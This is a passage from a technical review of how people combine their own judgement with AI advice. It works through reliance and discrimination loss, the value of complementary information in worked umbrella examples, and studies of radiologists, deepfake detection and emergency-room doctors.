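The difference $R - R_{\text{single}}$ is the most that anyone can gain by choosing between the advisers instead of sticking to one. The person achieves complementary performance if $B$ is above $R_{\text{single}}$. To calculate $R_\gamma$, the researcher ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be, then has the agent accept the AI's answers from the top of the list until it has accepted as many as the person did. (Guo and colleagues call this the mis-reliant rational benchmark.)

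The shortfall from the benchmark then has two parts, each measured as a share of the possible gain:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_\gamma}{R - R_{\text{single}}}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_\gamma - B}{R - R_{\text{single}}}.$$

*Reliance loss* is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. The beginner with the camera has only discrimination loss.

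### Ten disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right on each. Each right answer earns one point. The first column below gives the chance that the AI is right.

| Chance the AI is right | Rational agent | Best choice if following the AI eight times | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | AI | AI | AI |
| 0.8 | AI | AI | AI |
| 0.8 | AI | AI | AI |
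| 0.7 | AI | AI | Own answer |
| 0.7 | AI | AI | AI |
| 0.6 | AI | AI | AI |
| 0.4 | Own answer | AI | AI |
| 0.3 | Own answer | AI | AI |
| 0.2 | Own answer | Own answer | Own answer |
| 0.1 | Own answer | Own answer | AI |
| **Average payoff** | **0.75** | **0.69** | **0.57** |

The AI's chance of being right averages 0.55, so always following it earns 0.55 and never following it earns 0.45. The single-adviser baseline is therefore 0.55. A rational agent follows the AI in six cases and earns 0.75, so the possible gain is 0.20.

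The person follows the AI in eight cases, two too many. If they had chosen the best eight, they would have followed it unnecessarily in the 0.4 and 0.3 cases and earned 0.69. The reliance loss is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. In fact, they rejected the AI's answer in one of the 0.7 cases and accepted it in the 0.1 case, so they earned only 0.57. The discrimination loss is 0.12/0.20, or 60%. The remaining 10% is their gain over the baseline.

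This person over-relies on the AI, but warning them to trust it less could lower their payoff. Suppose the warning only makes them reject two more of the AI's answers, picked at random from the eight they had accepted. Those eight are right with an average probability of 0.575, so each extra rejection does more harm than good on average. The person's payoff falls to 0.54, below what they would have earned by accepting everything, even though their reliance level is now right.

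Even the rational agent scores below 100% on Schemmer's measures, switching to the AI's right answers about 82% of the time and resisting its wrong ones about 67% of the time.

Neither loss directly measures a skill. Someone who accepts all ten of the AI's answers without reading the questions earns 0.55. Their reliance loss is 100%. Their discrimination loss is zero because there is only one way to accept everything, yet they may have no idea when the AI is likely to be wrong. Discrimination loss is informative only about people who follow the AI some of the time.

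### Estimating the benchmarks from an experiment

Experimenters have to estimate the chances in the table's first column. Guo and colleagues imagine 200 participants who each judge whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with an AI's help, which gives 4,000 observations. The baseline and the participants' actual payoff are simple averages. For the rational benchmark, a program simulates a rational agent that follows whichever adviser did better on average when a given signal appeared. To calculate the benchmark at each participant's reliance level, the program ranks that participant's 20 cases and accepts the AI's answer in as many of them as the participant did.

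This works if the same signals recur. If each case is a different piece of text, every signal may appear only once. The simulated agent then overfits, treating accidents of the data as reliable patterns, and picks whichever adviser turned out to be right in each case. Its payoff is an upper bound on the true benchmark and can be far above it. In the ten-case example, the payoff would be 1.00 instead of 0.75, so the possible gain would appear to be 0.45 instead of 0.20.

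To get a lower bound, the program sorts similar signals into groups and makes the agent choose one adviser for each group. The agent loses information, so it can't be expected to beat the true benchmark. If the five cases with the highest chances formed one group and the other five another, the agent would follow the AI only in the first group. It would wrongly reject the AI's answer in the 0.6 case and earn 0.73. The agent overfits again if there are too many groups, so Guo and colleagues learn the choices from one part of the data and test them on the rest. They add groups only while the extra payoff justifies the growing gap between the results on the two parts.

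Finally, they recalculate everything on many random resamples of the observations, a method called bootstrapping, to see how much the estimates vary by chance. Bootstrapping doesn't remove overfitting, so the lower bound matters.

### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. Their main results use the overfitted upper bound, but they repeated the analysis with grouped signals and reached the same conclusions. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact size of any loss.

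In the first experiment, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), each participant judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. The reviews covered 20 Chicago hotels, and half were fake. The AI was a simple classifier that was right about 87% of the time. Each group of 80 participants had a different amount of help. Participants without help were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Those who saw the AI's prediction and a statement of its accuracy were right about 75% of the time. Lai and Tan concluded that predictions helped a great deal and that stating the AI's accuracy helped further.

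Both conclusions hold, but everyone would have done better by accepting every AI prediction. Guo and colleagues found that even a rational agent with access to both answers would barely have beaten the AI alone, because the human answers added so little. They conclude that the experiment was a poor place to look for complementary performance. People's failure to achieve it there is weak evidence that they are bad at combining their own judgement with an AI's.

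In the reanalysis, participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw the influential words highlighted, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when to follow the AI. This is a little surprising, since the figure was the same for every review. It could still have helped by showing people how sure they should be before overruling the AI. However, Lai and Tan found in a further test that people were more likely to trust predictions that came with an accuracy figure even when the figure was poor, so probably few participants reasoned this way.

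In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, so that neither had a clear advantage. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations. In every condition, people with the AI's help were more accurate than both the AI and unaided people. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy.

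That looks like over-reliance, and Bansal and colleagues interpreted it that way. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school questions and agreed that people followed the AI more often than a rational agent would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the loss to poor discrimination, meaning that people followed the AI on the wrong questions. Participants also achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the AI alone. The overfitted benchmark probably exaggerates how much was possible, because an agent that has learned from the data in effect already knows the answer to any question with a fixed answer.

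If the diagnosis is right, people need help recognising which answers to doubt, and telling them to be more sceptical would do little good. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that show how often the AI is right in similar cases, instead of how it arrived at its answer. Fok and Weld believe that explanations help only if people can use them to check the answer, as when an AI that claims a maze has a way out draws the path. Guo and colleagues disagree in their later paper on explanations, arguing that checkability matters only when an explanation directly reveals the state. Researchers can't tell from discrimination loss whether people misjudged the AI or themselves, or why they did so, so the 2024 framework can't settle the disagreement.

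In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants read each defendant's demographics, current charge and criminal history, then gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. One group saw the AI's recommendation along with the question, while the other answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise.

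Guo and colleagues scored both kinds of answer with the quadratic scoring rule and found that people did better when they stated probabilities. Part of this difference comes from the scoring rule itself, which treats a yes-or-no answer as a probability of 1 or 0 and so penalises it like any other exaggerated forecast. The comparison with unaided people is more informative. People with the AI's help beat them when stating probabilities, but not clearly when answering yes or no. The original study had also found that no single rule connected people's probabilities to their yes-or-no answers. Participants may have lost some of what they learned from the AI when they converted a belief into a decision.

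Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the group that answered first and the group that saw the AI's recommendation immediately. In the reanalysis, answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. People who answered first followed the AI at closer to the right rate, but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

### Quantity and quality of reliance

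*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction using only three numbers: the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that people accept, and the accuracy of the final decisions. The method doesn't need the answers people give before seeing the AI's, so it is easier to use when people see the AI's answer along with the case, as they often do outside the laboratory.

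Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions, and a person accepts seven of its answers and reverses the other three. If they accept the seven right answers, they score 100%. Each wrong answer they accept in place of a right one causes two errors, so the other possible scores are 80%, 60% and 40%. Someone who picked the seven at random would score 58% on average. These scores differ only because of which answers the person accepts, since the number accepted is always seven.

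To beat the AI, a person must reject more wrong answers than right ones, so someone who rejects too many answers can't beat it however well they choose. An AI with 90% accuracy gives only 10 wrong answers in 100, so anyone who rejects 20 or more of the 100 must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. In general, if the AI's accuracy is *c*, the person must accept a share of answers greater than 2*c* − 1. They can accept nearly all the answers and still beat the AI, as long as they reject a few and most of those are wrong.

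Schoeffer and colleagues measure quality on a scale from 0, the worst accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate, to 1, the best. In their example, people accept half the answers of a 70%-accurate AI at random and so get half their decisions right. One explanation reduces acceptance to 30% and another raises it to 90%. Both raise accuracy to 60%, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would call them equally good. But quality is 1 with the first explanation, because people accept only correct answers, and 0 with the second, because they reject only correct answers.

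The method has been applied to an experiment by Liu and colleagues on two kinds of explanation. People given one kind accepted about 86% of the answers from an AI that was right 67% of the time. They rejected a right answer in 10% of all cases and a wrong one in 4%, which is slightly worse than rejecting the same number of answers at random. Their final accuracy was 61.5%, lower than the AI's.

Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate how often people might beat an AI by luck. In the example with ten questions, someone who accepts seven of the AI's answers at random has an 18% chance of scoring above the AI's 70%. Even with 100 questions, someone who accepts 95 of a 60%-accurate AI's answers at random has about a 31% chance of beating it. When a small experiment reports complementary performance, the result may therefore be due to luck.

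Schoeffer and colleagues differ from Guo and colleagues mainly by judging choices in hindsight. The person with the ten disagreements accepted 80% of the answers of an AI that was right 55% of the time. By Schoeffer's formula, the best possible accuracy at that acceptance rate is 75%, but reaching it requires knowing which answers are right. With only the available information, the highest expected accuracy is 69%. The two methods can lead to opposite recommendations. If an AI has a 70% chance of being right in every case and the person knows nothing else, the best policy is to accept every answer. Schoeffer and colleagues define accepting more than 70% as over-reliance, although they show that the person's expected accuracy rises with each answer accepted.

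The quality score is harder to compare between studies than Schoeffer and colleagues suggest, because their formula includes the AI's accuracy even though they describe the score as independent of it. People who accept 70% of the AI's answers and get 80% of their decisions right score 0.67 if the AI is 70% accurate, and the maximum of 1 if it is 90% accurate.

The two methods give fairly similar results on similar questions. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which some participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. Compared with the other participants, they accepted the AI's answers at a rate closer to the AI's accuracy, but their final answers were less accurate. As in the re-arrest experiment, answering first seems to have corrected how often people followed the AI without improving their choice of when to follow it.

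### Answers that neither adviser gave

In Guo and colleagues' framework, the decision-maker can submit only the human's answer or the AI's. This restriction does no harm on a yes-or-no question, because there is no third answer. On other questions, the best answer may be one that neither the human nor the AI gave.

Suppose half of all patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A doctor examines one of these patients and puts the chance of disease at 60%, and an AI, using independent evidence, puts it at 80%. These are odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. Because the prior odds are even and the evidence is independent, the combined odds are their product, 6 to 1, or a chance of about 86%. Someone who has to choose between 60% and 80% can't report 86%. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, a person might choose A with C a close second, while the AI chooses B with C a close second, so that their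 combined evidence favors C.

In such tasks, people can do better than the benchmark. Participants in the re-arrest experiment could state any probability, so a person who blended the two estimates well could have beaten a rational agent who had to pick one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would need extending to answers on a continuous scale, and the measure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* drops the restriction to two answers.

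## Measuring what new information adds to existing decisions

To measure what an AI adds to a doctor's judgement, a researcher has to treat both answers as evidence about the patient rather than as two options to choose between. Guo and colleagues propose such a measure in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (ICLR 2026), the paper that supplied the umbrella payoffs.

Their method starts from decisions a person has already made. As in the car-park example, the best payoff that a rational agent can reach from the decisions alone measures the useful information in them. The agent then receives the new signal as well. The *complementary information value* of the signal is the rise in expected payoff,

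$$C(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D),$$

where *D* is the person's decisions, *V* is the new signal and *R* is the rational benchmark.

Like the value of any free signal, this value can't be negative. It is zero if the signal can't improve the decision, or if the person's decisions already reflect all its useful information. An AI that is very informative alone may therefore add little to a particular person's decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that better benchmark scores are evidence of an AI's value alone, but when the AI assists a person, its joint value with that person's information usually matters more.

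### A commuter who reads the sky

Suppose the commuter with the 80% rain alert also looks out the window. They judge the weather correctly on 70% of rainy days and 70% of dry days, and within each group their mistakes are independent of the app's.

Without the alert, the chance of rain is 50% when the sky looks rainy, so they take the umbrella. When the sky looks dry, the chance is about 16%, so they leave it at home. They get soaked on 9% of days and carry the umbrella needlessly on 21%, for an average loss of 9 + 10.5 = 19.5. If they never took it, the average loss would be 30, so the sky alone is worth 10.5. The alert alone is worth 17.

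With both signals there are four kinds of day.

| Sky looks | Alert | Share of days | Chance of rain | Best action | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | Yes | 21% | 80% | Take | 2.1 |
| Dry | Yes | 17% | 42% | Take | 4.9 |
| Rainy | No | 21% | 20% | Leave | 4.2 |
| Dry | No | 41% | 4% | Leave | 1.8 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | | **13.0** |

The lowest cost achievable using the commuter's decisions alone is 19.5. Adding the alert lowers it to 13, so the value of the alert is 6.5. But the lowest cost using the alert alone is also 13, so the commuter's decisions add nothing to the alert.

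The credit each source gets therefore depends on which one comes first. Guo and colleagues average the gain from each signal over every order in which the signals could arrive, a method Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Here the alert adds 17 if it comes first and 6.5 if it comes second, for an average of 11.75. The sky adds 10.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 5.25. The two averages add up to the full 17. Averaging also gives credit to signals that are useful only together. For example, if a player wins a prize whenever two fair coins match, seeing one coin doesn't help predict the result, but seeing both reveals it.

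Complementary value covers only the information missing from a person's decisions, and leaves out information they have but misuse. Suppose a second commuter reads the sky as well as the first but always does the opposite of what it suggests, at an average cost of 45.5. The rational agent knows this pattern and can reverse the decisions to lower the cost to 19.5, so the alert's complementary value is still 6.5. But the commuter would save 32.5 by obeying the alert. Advice can help a person by more than its complementary value if it also stops them misusing what they already know.

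### What decisions reveal and what they hide

The method assumes that any information people use will show up as variation in their decisions. For example, a commuter who takes the wind into account carries the umbrella more often in some winds than in others, so their decisions follow the weather more closely. Guo, Wu and colleagues stated this assumption in 2024 in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, which presents an early version of the measure. In their paper on explanations, Guo and colleagues compare the assumption to economic models of signalling, in which actions reveal what people privately know.

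The assumption doesn't cover information that people have but don't use. If a commuter reads the sky but carries an umbrella every day out of caution, the commuter's decisions contain no information. The alert's complementary value is therefore 17, although it would add only 6.5 to what the commuter already knows.

A yes-or-no decision can also hide much of the information the person used. Suppose the commuter distinguishes three kinds of sky. The table shows 100 typical days.

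| Sky | Rainy days | Dry days | Chance of rain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9 | 1 | 90% | Take |
| Grey | 12 | 20 | 37.5% | Take |
| Clear | 9 | 49 | 16% | Leave |

These umbrella decisions match the weather as often as before, so an analyst who sees only the decisions still calculates that the alert adds 6.5 and that the commuter adds nothing to the alert. Both figures are too low. When the commuter takes the umbrella and there is no alert, the analyst puts the chance of rain at 20% and concludes that the commuter should leave it at home. But if the sky is black, the chance is still 69%, and the commuter should take it. This again assumes that the alert's mistakes are independent of the sky, given the weather. An agent who knew both the alert and the colour of the sky could reduce the cost from 13 to 11.6. The alert adds 7.9 to what the commuter knows, and the commuter's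 knowledge adds 1.4 to the alert.

Hidden information can also make a signal look more useful than it is. Suppose the new signal is a weather camera that reports the colour of the sky, and the analyst uses the quadratic scoring rule. The agent's expected penalty is 0.181 with the umbrella decisions alone and 0.160 with the camera added. The analyst therefore credits the camera with an improvement of 0.021, even though the commuter had already seen the colour of the sky and acted on it.

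Asking people for probabilities keeps most of the information that is lost when only their decisions are recorded, because 90% and 37.5% are different answers even if both lead to taking an umbrella. Some information may still be lost, since two commuters might both say 40%, one judging by the clouds and the other by the wind. An app that relies on satellite images of clouds would add more for the commuter who judged by the wind.

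Researchers can also use people's decisions to find out whether they know something that isn't in the recorded data. In their paper on explanations, Guo and colleagues propose calculating the benchmark with the recorded data alone, then again with the person's decisions added. If adding the decisions raises the benchmark, the person has brought in information from elsewhere.

### Estimating the value from past cases

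In practice nobody knows the joint distribution, so Guo and colleagues estimate complementary value from a record of past cases. Each case needs the person's decision, the new signal and the true state. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a decision-only model, which predicts the state from the person's decision, and a combined model, which predicts it from the decision and the signal.
2. In each case, take the probability from each model and find the action with the highest expected payoff.
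3. Score both actions against what actually happened.
4. Average the difference over all the cases.

For the commuter with the 70% sky reading, the two models lead to different actions on 380 of 1,000 typical days. On 170 of these days, the commuter leaves the umbrella at home but the app issues an alert. Taking the umbrella on those days prevents 72 soakings and adds 98 needless trips with it, a gain of 7,200 − 4,900 = 2,300. On the other 210 days, the commuter takes the umbrella but the app issues no alert. Leaving the umbrella at home on those days avoids 168 needless trips with it and causes 42 soakings, a gain of 8,400 − 4,200 = 4,200. The total gain is 6,500 over 1,000 days, or 6.5 per day, as before.

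Overfitting is a danger here too. Suppose the new signal is the serial number on the commuter's bus ticket, which is different every day. A model that had memorised the record could use the number to look up whether it had rained, and the number would appear to be worth 19.5, three times as much as the alert. Guo and colleagues therefore call for cross-validation, which means holding back each part of the record in turn to test models fitted on the rest. The estimated value of a useless signal should then be close to zero. It may even be slightly negative, although the true value can't be.

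The models also need to be calibrated, so that it rains on about 20% of the days when they predict a 20% chance of rain. An error matters when it moves a probability across the decision threshold. Such an error in the combined model makes the signal look less valuable. If that model gives 35% where the truth is 20%, on days with an umbrella and no alert, the agent keeps the umbrella and the alert's estimated value drops from 6.5 to 2.3. An error in the decision-only model can make the signal look more valuable. If that model gives 30% where the truth is 50%, whenever the commuter takes the umbrella, the agent never takes it and the alert appears to add 17.

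Guo and colleagues prove that the estimate falls short by at most twice the combined model's average calibration error, multiplied by the range of the payoffs. Umbrella payoffs run from −100 to 0, so an average error of one percentage point could make the estimate at most 2 points too low. The theorem limits only underestimation, but the same argument applied to the decision-only model would limit overestimation, so analysts should check the calibration of both models. Even a perfectly calibrated model can miss a signal's value. If it rains on 30% of days, a model that gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst who used it would find no value in any signal. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares the estimate with the best use of the model's output, not the best use of the signal.

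Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested how much miscalibration can distort a closely related estimate, the value a human's judgement adds to a model's prediction. They used simulated cases in which they knew the true value. With well-fitted predictors, they never found a positive value where the true value was zero. They then multiplied or divided the predicted odds by about 2.7; multiplying by that much turns a 20% prediction into 40%. In one setting, distorting the model-only prediction made the estimate positive in about half of the cases whose true value was zero. In another, distorting the combined prediction did so in 23% to 40% of cases.

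Only part of this result applies to Guo and colleagues' algorithm. Shah and colleagues use the predicted probabilities to calculate the gain, whereas the algorithm scores each action against the true state. An error in the combined prediction would therefore lower the algorithm's estimate of the gain, but an error in the baseline prediction would still raise it.

The estimated value of information also depends on the choice of model. Guo and colleagues estimated the value of chest X-ray images, without any human decisions, using three kinds of model. A neural network gave 0.076, linear regression 0.086 and gradient-boosted trees 0.108, so the highest estimate was over 40% above the lowest. They prefer the boosted trees because these had the lowest calibration error, 0.026. But by their theorem, an error of that size could leave up to 0.052 of value undetected, about half of the estimate.

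The neural network's predictions earned the highest average payoff of the three models but produced the lowest estimate. The two rankings should agree, because under the quadratic rule the estimate should be the average payoff minus a baseline that is the same for every model. The experiment provides good evidence that the choice of model matters, but little guidance on which one to choose.

### When nobody knows the payoff function

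A doctor may worry more about a missed diagnosis in a young patient than in an old one, so a hospital may have no single payoff function. Guo and colleagues therefore compare signals across all proper scoring rules. When the state is binary, checking every decision threshold is enough to do this.

The quadratic rule shows why. Imagine a crowd of commuters with every possible threshold *t* between 0 and 1. For each of them, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs *t* and getting soaked costs 1 − *t*, so taking the umbrella is best when the chance of rain is above *t*. They all hear the same forecast *p*. Those with thresholds below *p* take umbrellas and the rest don't. Adding up their losses, with a factor of 2 for scale, gives

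$$\int_0^p 2t\,dt = p^2 \ \text{ on a dry day}, \qquad \int_p^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-p)^2 \ \text{ on a rainy day}.$$

The quadratic rule averages over all thresholds with equal weight, and other proper scoring rules weight them differently. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much under any weighting, and so in every decision about the same state. It therefore ranks at least as high as the other in the Blackwell order. Guo and colleagues check thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

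The two rain apps from earlier fail this test because each is worth more than the other at some thresholds. The app that never misses rain but gives false alarms on half of dry days is worth more at thresholds below about 22%. The 80% alert is worth more between about 22% and 63%, and neither app is worth anything above that. A developer who doesn't know the users' thresholds can't say which app is better, but can say which range of thresholds each app suits.

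To compare what two signals add to a person's decisions, the analyst runs the same check on their complementary values. The ranking may change, because an app that only repeats the commuter's own reading of the sky could rank above a weaker, independent app when each is used alone and still add nothing to the commuter's decisions.

In their paper on explanations, Guo and colleagues also suggest reporting a signal's lowest value across all thresholds. This is less useful than the ranking, because the lowest value is zero for nearly any signal that leaves some doubt. The 80% alert, for example, is worth nothing at thresholds below 10% or above 63%. An analyst would learn more from the lowest value over the range of thresholds that real users might have.

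### Radiologists' reports and chest X-ray models

Guo and colleagues first demonstrated the method on records from a large teaching hospital in Boston. The state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they defined by the results of two blood tests. They fine-tuned five image models to predict it from chest X-rays. For the human decisions, they used the radiologists' written reports, which a rule-based program labeled positive, negative or uncertain. They estimated the joint distribution from 12,229 X-rays not used in fine-tuning, and used the quadratic rule as the payoff function.

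Every model added to the reports at least 20% of the total available value, which is what a rational agent could achieve with the label and all five predictions. The labels also added value to every model. VisionTransformer ranked first of the five models at every threshold and Inception v3 ranked last, so a hospital could choose between them without deciding how bad a missed case is, though the differences were small.

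The finding that radiologists add information to the models is more secure than the finding that the models add information to the radiologists. A rational agent can't do worse with a full report than with a one-word summary of it, so the full reports must add at least as much to the models as the labels did. There is no such guarantee for what the models add to the radiologists. Some of that value may come from signs in the X-ray that the radiologist missed, but some may come from details that the radiologist described and the labelling program discarded, such as how enlarged the heart was. A model would then get credit for information that was already in the radiologist's report. The algorithm can also work with free text, so fitting it to the full reports would be a way to test this.

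The radiologists also had a different task from the models, because they were describing an image while the models had learned to predict blood tests. Their reports are a reasonable source of information about the heart, but they weren't decisions about this state under this payoff function, so a gap between the reports and the models isn't evidence of bad judgement. A gain under the quadratic rule also doesn't guarantee a better treatment decision. Shah and colleagues show that a signal can improve forecasts and still have no value for decisions made at the threshold a clinic uses.

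### People and an AI judging deepfakes

The second demonstration uses an experiment from *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021). Participants watched videos and stated, to the nearest percentage point, how confident they were that each was a deepfake. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their answer. Guo and colleagues analysed the answers of 5,524 participants, again using the quadratic rule. Here, the total available value is what a rational agent could achieve using the participant's first and final answers, the AI's estimate and seven hand-labelled features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

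| Source | Share of the total available value |
|---|---|
| People's first answers | About 15% |
| The AI's estimates | About 65% |
| People's answers after seeing the AI's estimate | About 30% |

These shares are easy to misread as accuracy. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) summarises the original results as 66% accuracy for people, 65% for the model and 73% for people with the model's help. The 2022 journal version of the original study also describes people and the model as similarly accurate, with different kinds of mistakes. Given their similar accuracy, it is surprising that the model's estimates contain four times as much useful information as people's answers.

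Part of the explanation may be that the accuracies come from different videos. The model's 65% is its accuracy on 4,000 videos held back for testing. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed the same experiment and put the model's accuracy at 78% on the 54 videos in their data. A modest lead in accuracy is a large lead in value under the quadratic rule. If half the videos are fake and a source gives yes-or-no answers that are right with probability *a* for real and fake videos alike, its share of the value of perfect knowledge is

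$$1 - \frac{a(1-a)}{0.25} = (2a-1)^2.$$

The formula gives an information share of 10% at 66% accuracy, 21% at 73%, and 31% at 78%. So the AI's help could double the information in people's answers, as Guo and colleagues found, while improving their accuracy by only a few percentage points.

The comparison also favours the AI for reasons largely unrelated to skill. The AI gives the same estimate every time it sees a video, whereas the human share describes a single answer from an unidentified participant. One person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%, but an agent who can't tell the two people apart has to treat all 70% answers alike. The 15% therefore doesn't measure what a group knows collectively, or how useful one person's answers would be to someone who knew their habits. And with so few videos, the AI may have given some exact scores to only one video, so overfitting may inflate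 its share.

The 30% is more informative because participants could see the AI's estimate when they gave their final answers. If they had copied it every time, their answers would have contained the AI's full 65%, so more than half of the information in the estimates was lost. Guo and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI without processing the information behind its predictions, but this explanation fits poorly with such a large loss.

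A more likely explanation is that people mostly kept their first answers. Across ten datasets, including this one, Berger and colleagues found that when the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. This was not necessarily unreasonable, since participants lacked the rational agent's full record of how the AI's estimates related to the truth.

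Guo and colleagues also calculated how much each of the seven features would add to people's first answers and to the AI's estimates. Knowing whether a face flickered would add more to people's answers, so people have more to gain from learning to look for it. Knowing whether the video showed a person with dark skin would add more to the AI's estimates, which suggests that people's answers already reflected this feature more than the AI's did. Seeing the AI's estimate hardly changed what most features would add to people's answers, though it slightly reduced what flickering would add.

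These results are correlations, so they can't establish which cues people or the AI used. The AI's estimates could contain the information in a flickering face because the model detects flicker, or because it detects another flaw that tends to appear in the same videos. In the second case, teaching people to look for flicker could still help them, but explaining the AI's prediction in terms of flicker would be wrong.

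## Why useful knowledge can have no value for a decision

In the umbrella example, the commuter's reading of the sky added no value to the decision beyond the app's alert, because it never changed what the commuter should do. After an alert, the sky moves the chance of rain from 63% to either 80% or 42%, both above the decision threshold of 1/3. Without an alert, it moves the chance from 10% to either 20% or 4%, both below the threshold. The sky still improves the forecast, reducing the average penalty under the quadratic rule from 0.143 to 0.126.

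Now suppose that the loss from getting soaked is only 50, the same as from carrying an umbrella needlessly. The threshold rises to 1/2, so the commuter should leave the umbrella at home when there is an alert but the sky looks dry. That happens on 170 of 1,000 days. Taking the umbrella on those days would mean carrying it needlessly 98 times, a loss of 4,900, whereas leaving it means getting soaked 72 times, a loss of 3,600. The sky reading is now worth 1.3 per day, although the commuter knows no more about the weather than before.

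For someone who has the alert, the sky reading has value if their threshold is between 4% and 20% or between 42% and 80%, and no value otherwise. Any signal is worthless only if the same action stays best whatever the signal shows. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove this condition formally in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They also show that information is especially valuable to someone undecided between two actions, because a little of it can settle the choice.

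### A test for human expertise

The same gap between knowing more and deciding better affects attempts to find out whether experts add anything to an algorithm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, ask whether an expert's judgement still predicts the outcome among cases that look the same to the algorithm. If it doesn't, the judgement *h* and the state *ω* are independent given the recorded features *x*:

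$$\omega \perp h \mid x.$$

They tested this on 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whether to admit or discharge each patient, and could consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin level. The outcome was whether the patient needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or had to return within 30 days of being discharged.

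Alur and colleagues paired patients who matched on all nine facts, then randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond those facts, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes as well as the real ones did. They repeated the random swaps 1,000 times and counted how often the swapped decisions contained as few errors as the real ones.

Most swaps don't change the number of errors, because the two patients had the same outcome or received the same decision. Among 1,000 matched pairs, only 44 swaps would have changed it, 42 by adding errors and 2 by removing them. If the doctors had no extra information, this split would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

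Yet the doctors were right only 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, although about 42% had one of the bad outcomes. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have missed 27% of the serious cases, while the doctors missed about 1%.

A positive result shows that the expert's judgement contains information that no algorithm could extract from the same features. For example, a doctor may learn that a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out. This conclusion requires that the decision doesn't itself affect the outcome. Here it might, since urgent procedures in hospital counted as bad outcomes and a discharged patient could not have one without returning. (*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose decisions are meant to affect outcomes.)

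The test can't show what the information is worth. Any swap that changes the errors either adds one wrongful discharge and one needless admission or removes one of each, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other. Alur and colleagues see this as an advantage, because doctors and patients may disagree about how bad each error is. But the test would also give the same result for a commuter to whom the sky reading is worth 1.3 and one to whom it is worth nothing.

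### Cases that no available model can tell apart

Exact matches are rare in complicated data, and no two chest X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for cases that are *algorithmically indistinguishable*. They choose a class of models that someone could realistically use, then sort the cases into groups within which none of those models is much use. Formally, in each group *G*, every model *f* in the class must satisfy

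$$\left|\mathrm{Cov}\left(f(x),\omega \mid x\in G\right)\right| \le \alpha$$

for some small *α*. If the expert's judgement still varies with the outcome inside a group, the expert knows something that the models miss.

The groups also show where to use that knowledge. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, the models can't distinguish them from the healthy, and a doctor correctly identifies 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy. Forecasting a 50% chance of illness for everyone gives a quadratic penalty of 0.25. Forecasting 70% when the doctor says "ill" and 30% otherwise reduces it to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that using the expert's judgement this way improves on every model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, minus an allowance of 2*α*.

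Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays assessed by eight leading image models and three radiologists. On average, the radiologists were no better than the models at detecting a collapsed lung. But in a group of 148 patients, all eight models predicted a collapse every time, while the radiologists' answers correlated with the truth. They conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on nearly 30% of patients.

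Whether a hospital should act on those answers is a separate question. In the group, the reported rates correspond to 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without.

| | Healthy patients correctly cleared | Ill patients missed | Chance of illness after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 49% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 59% |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 47% |

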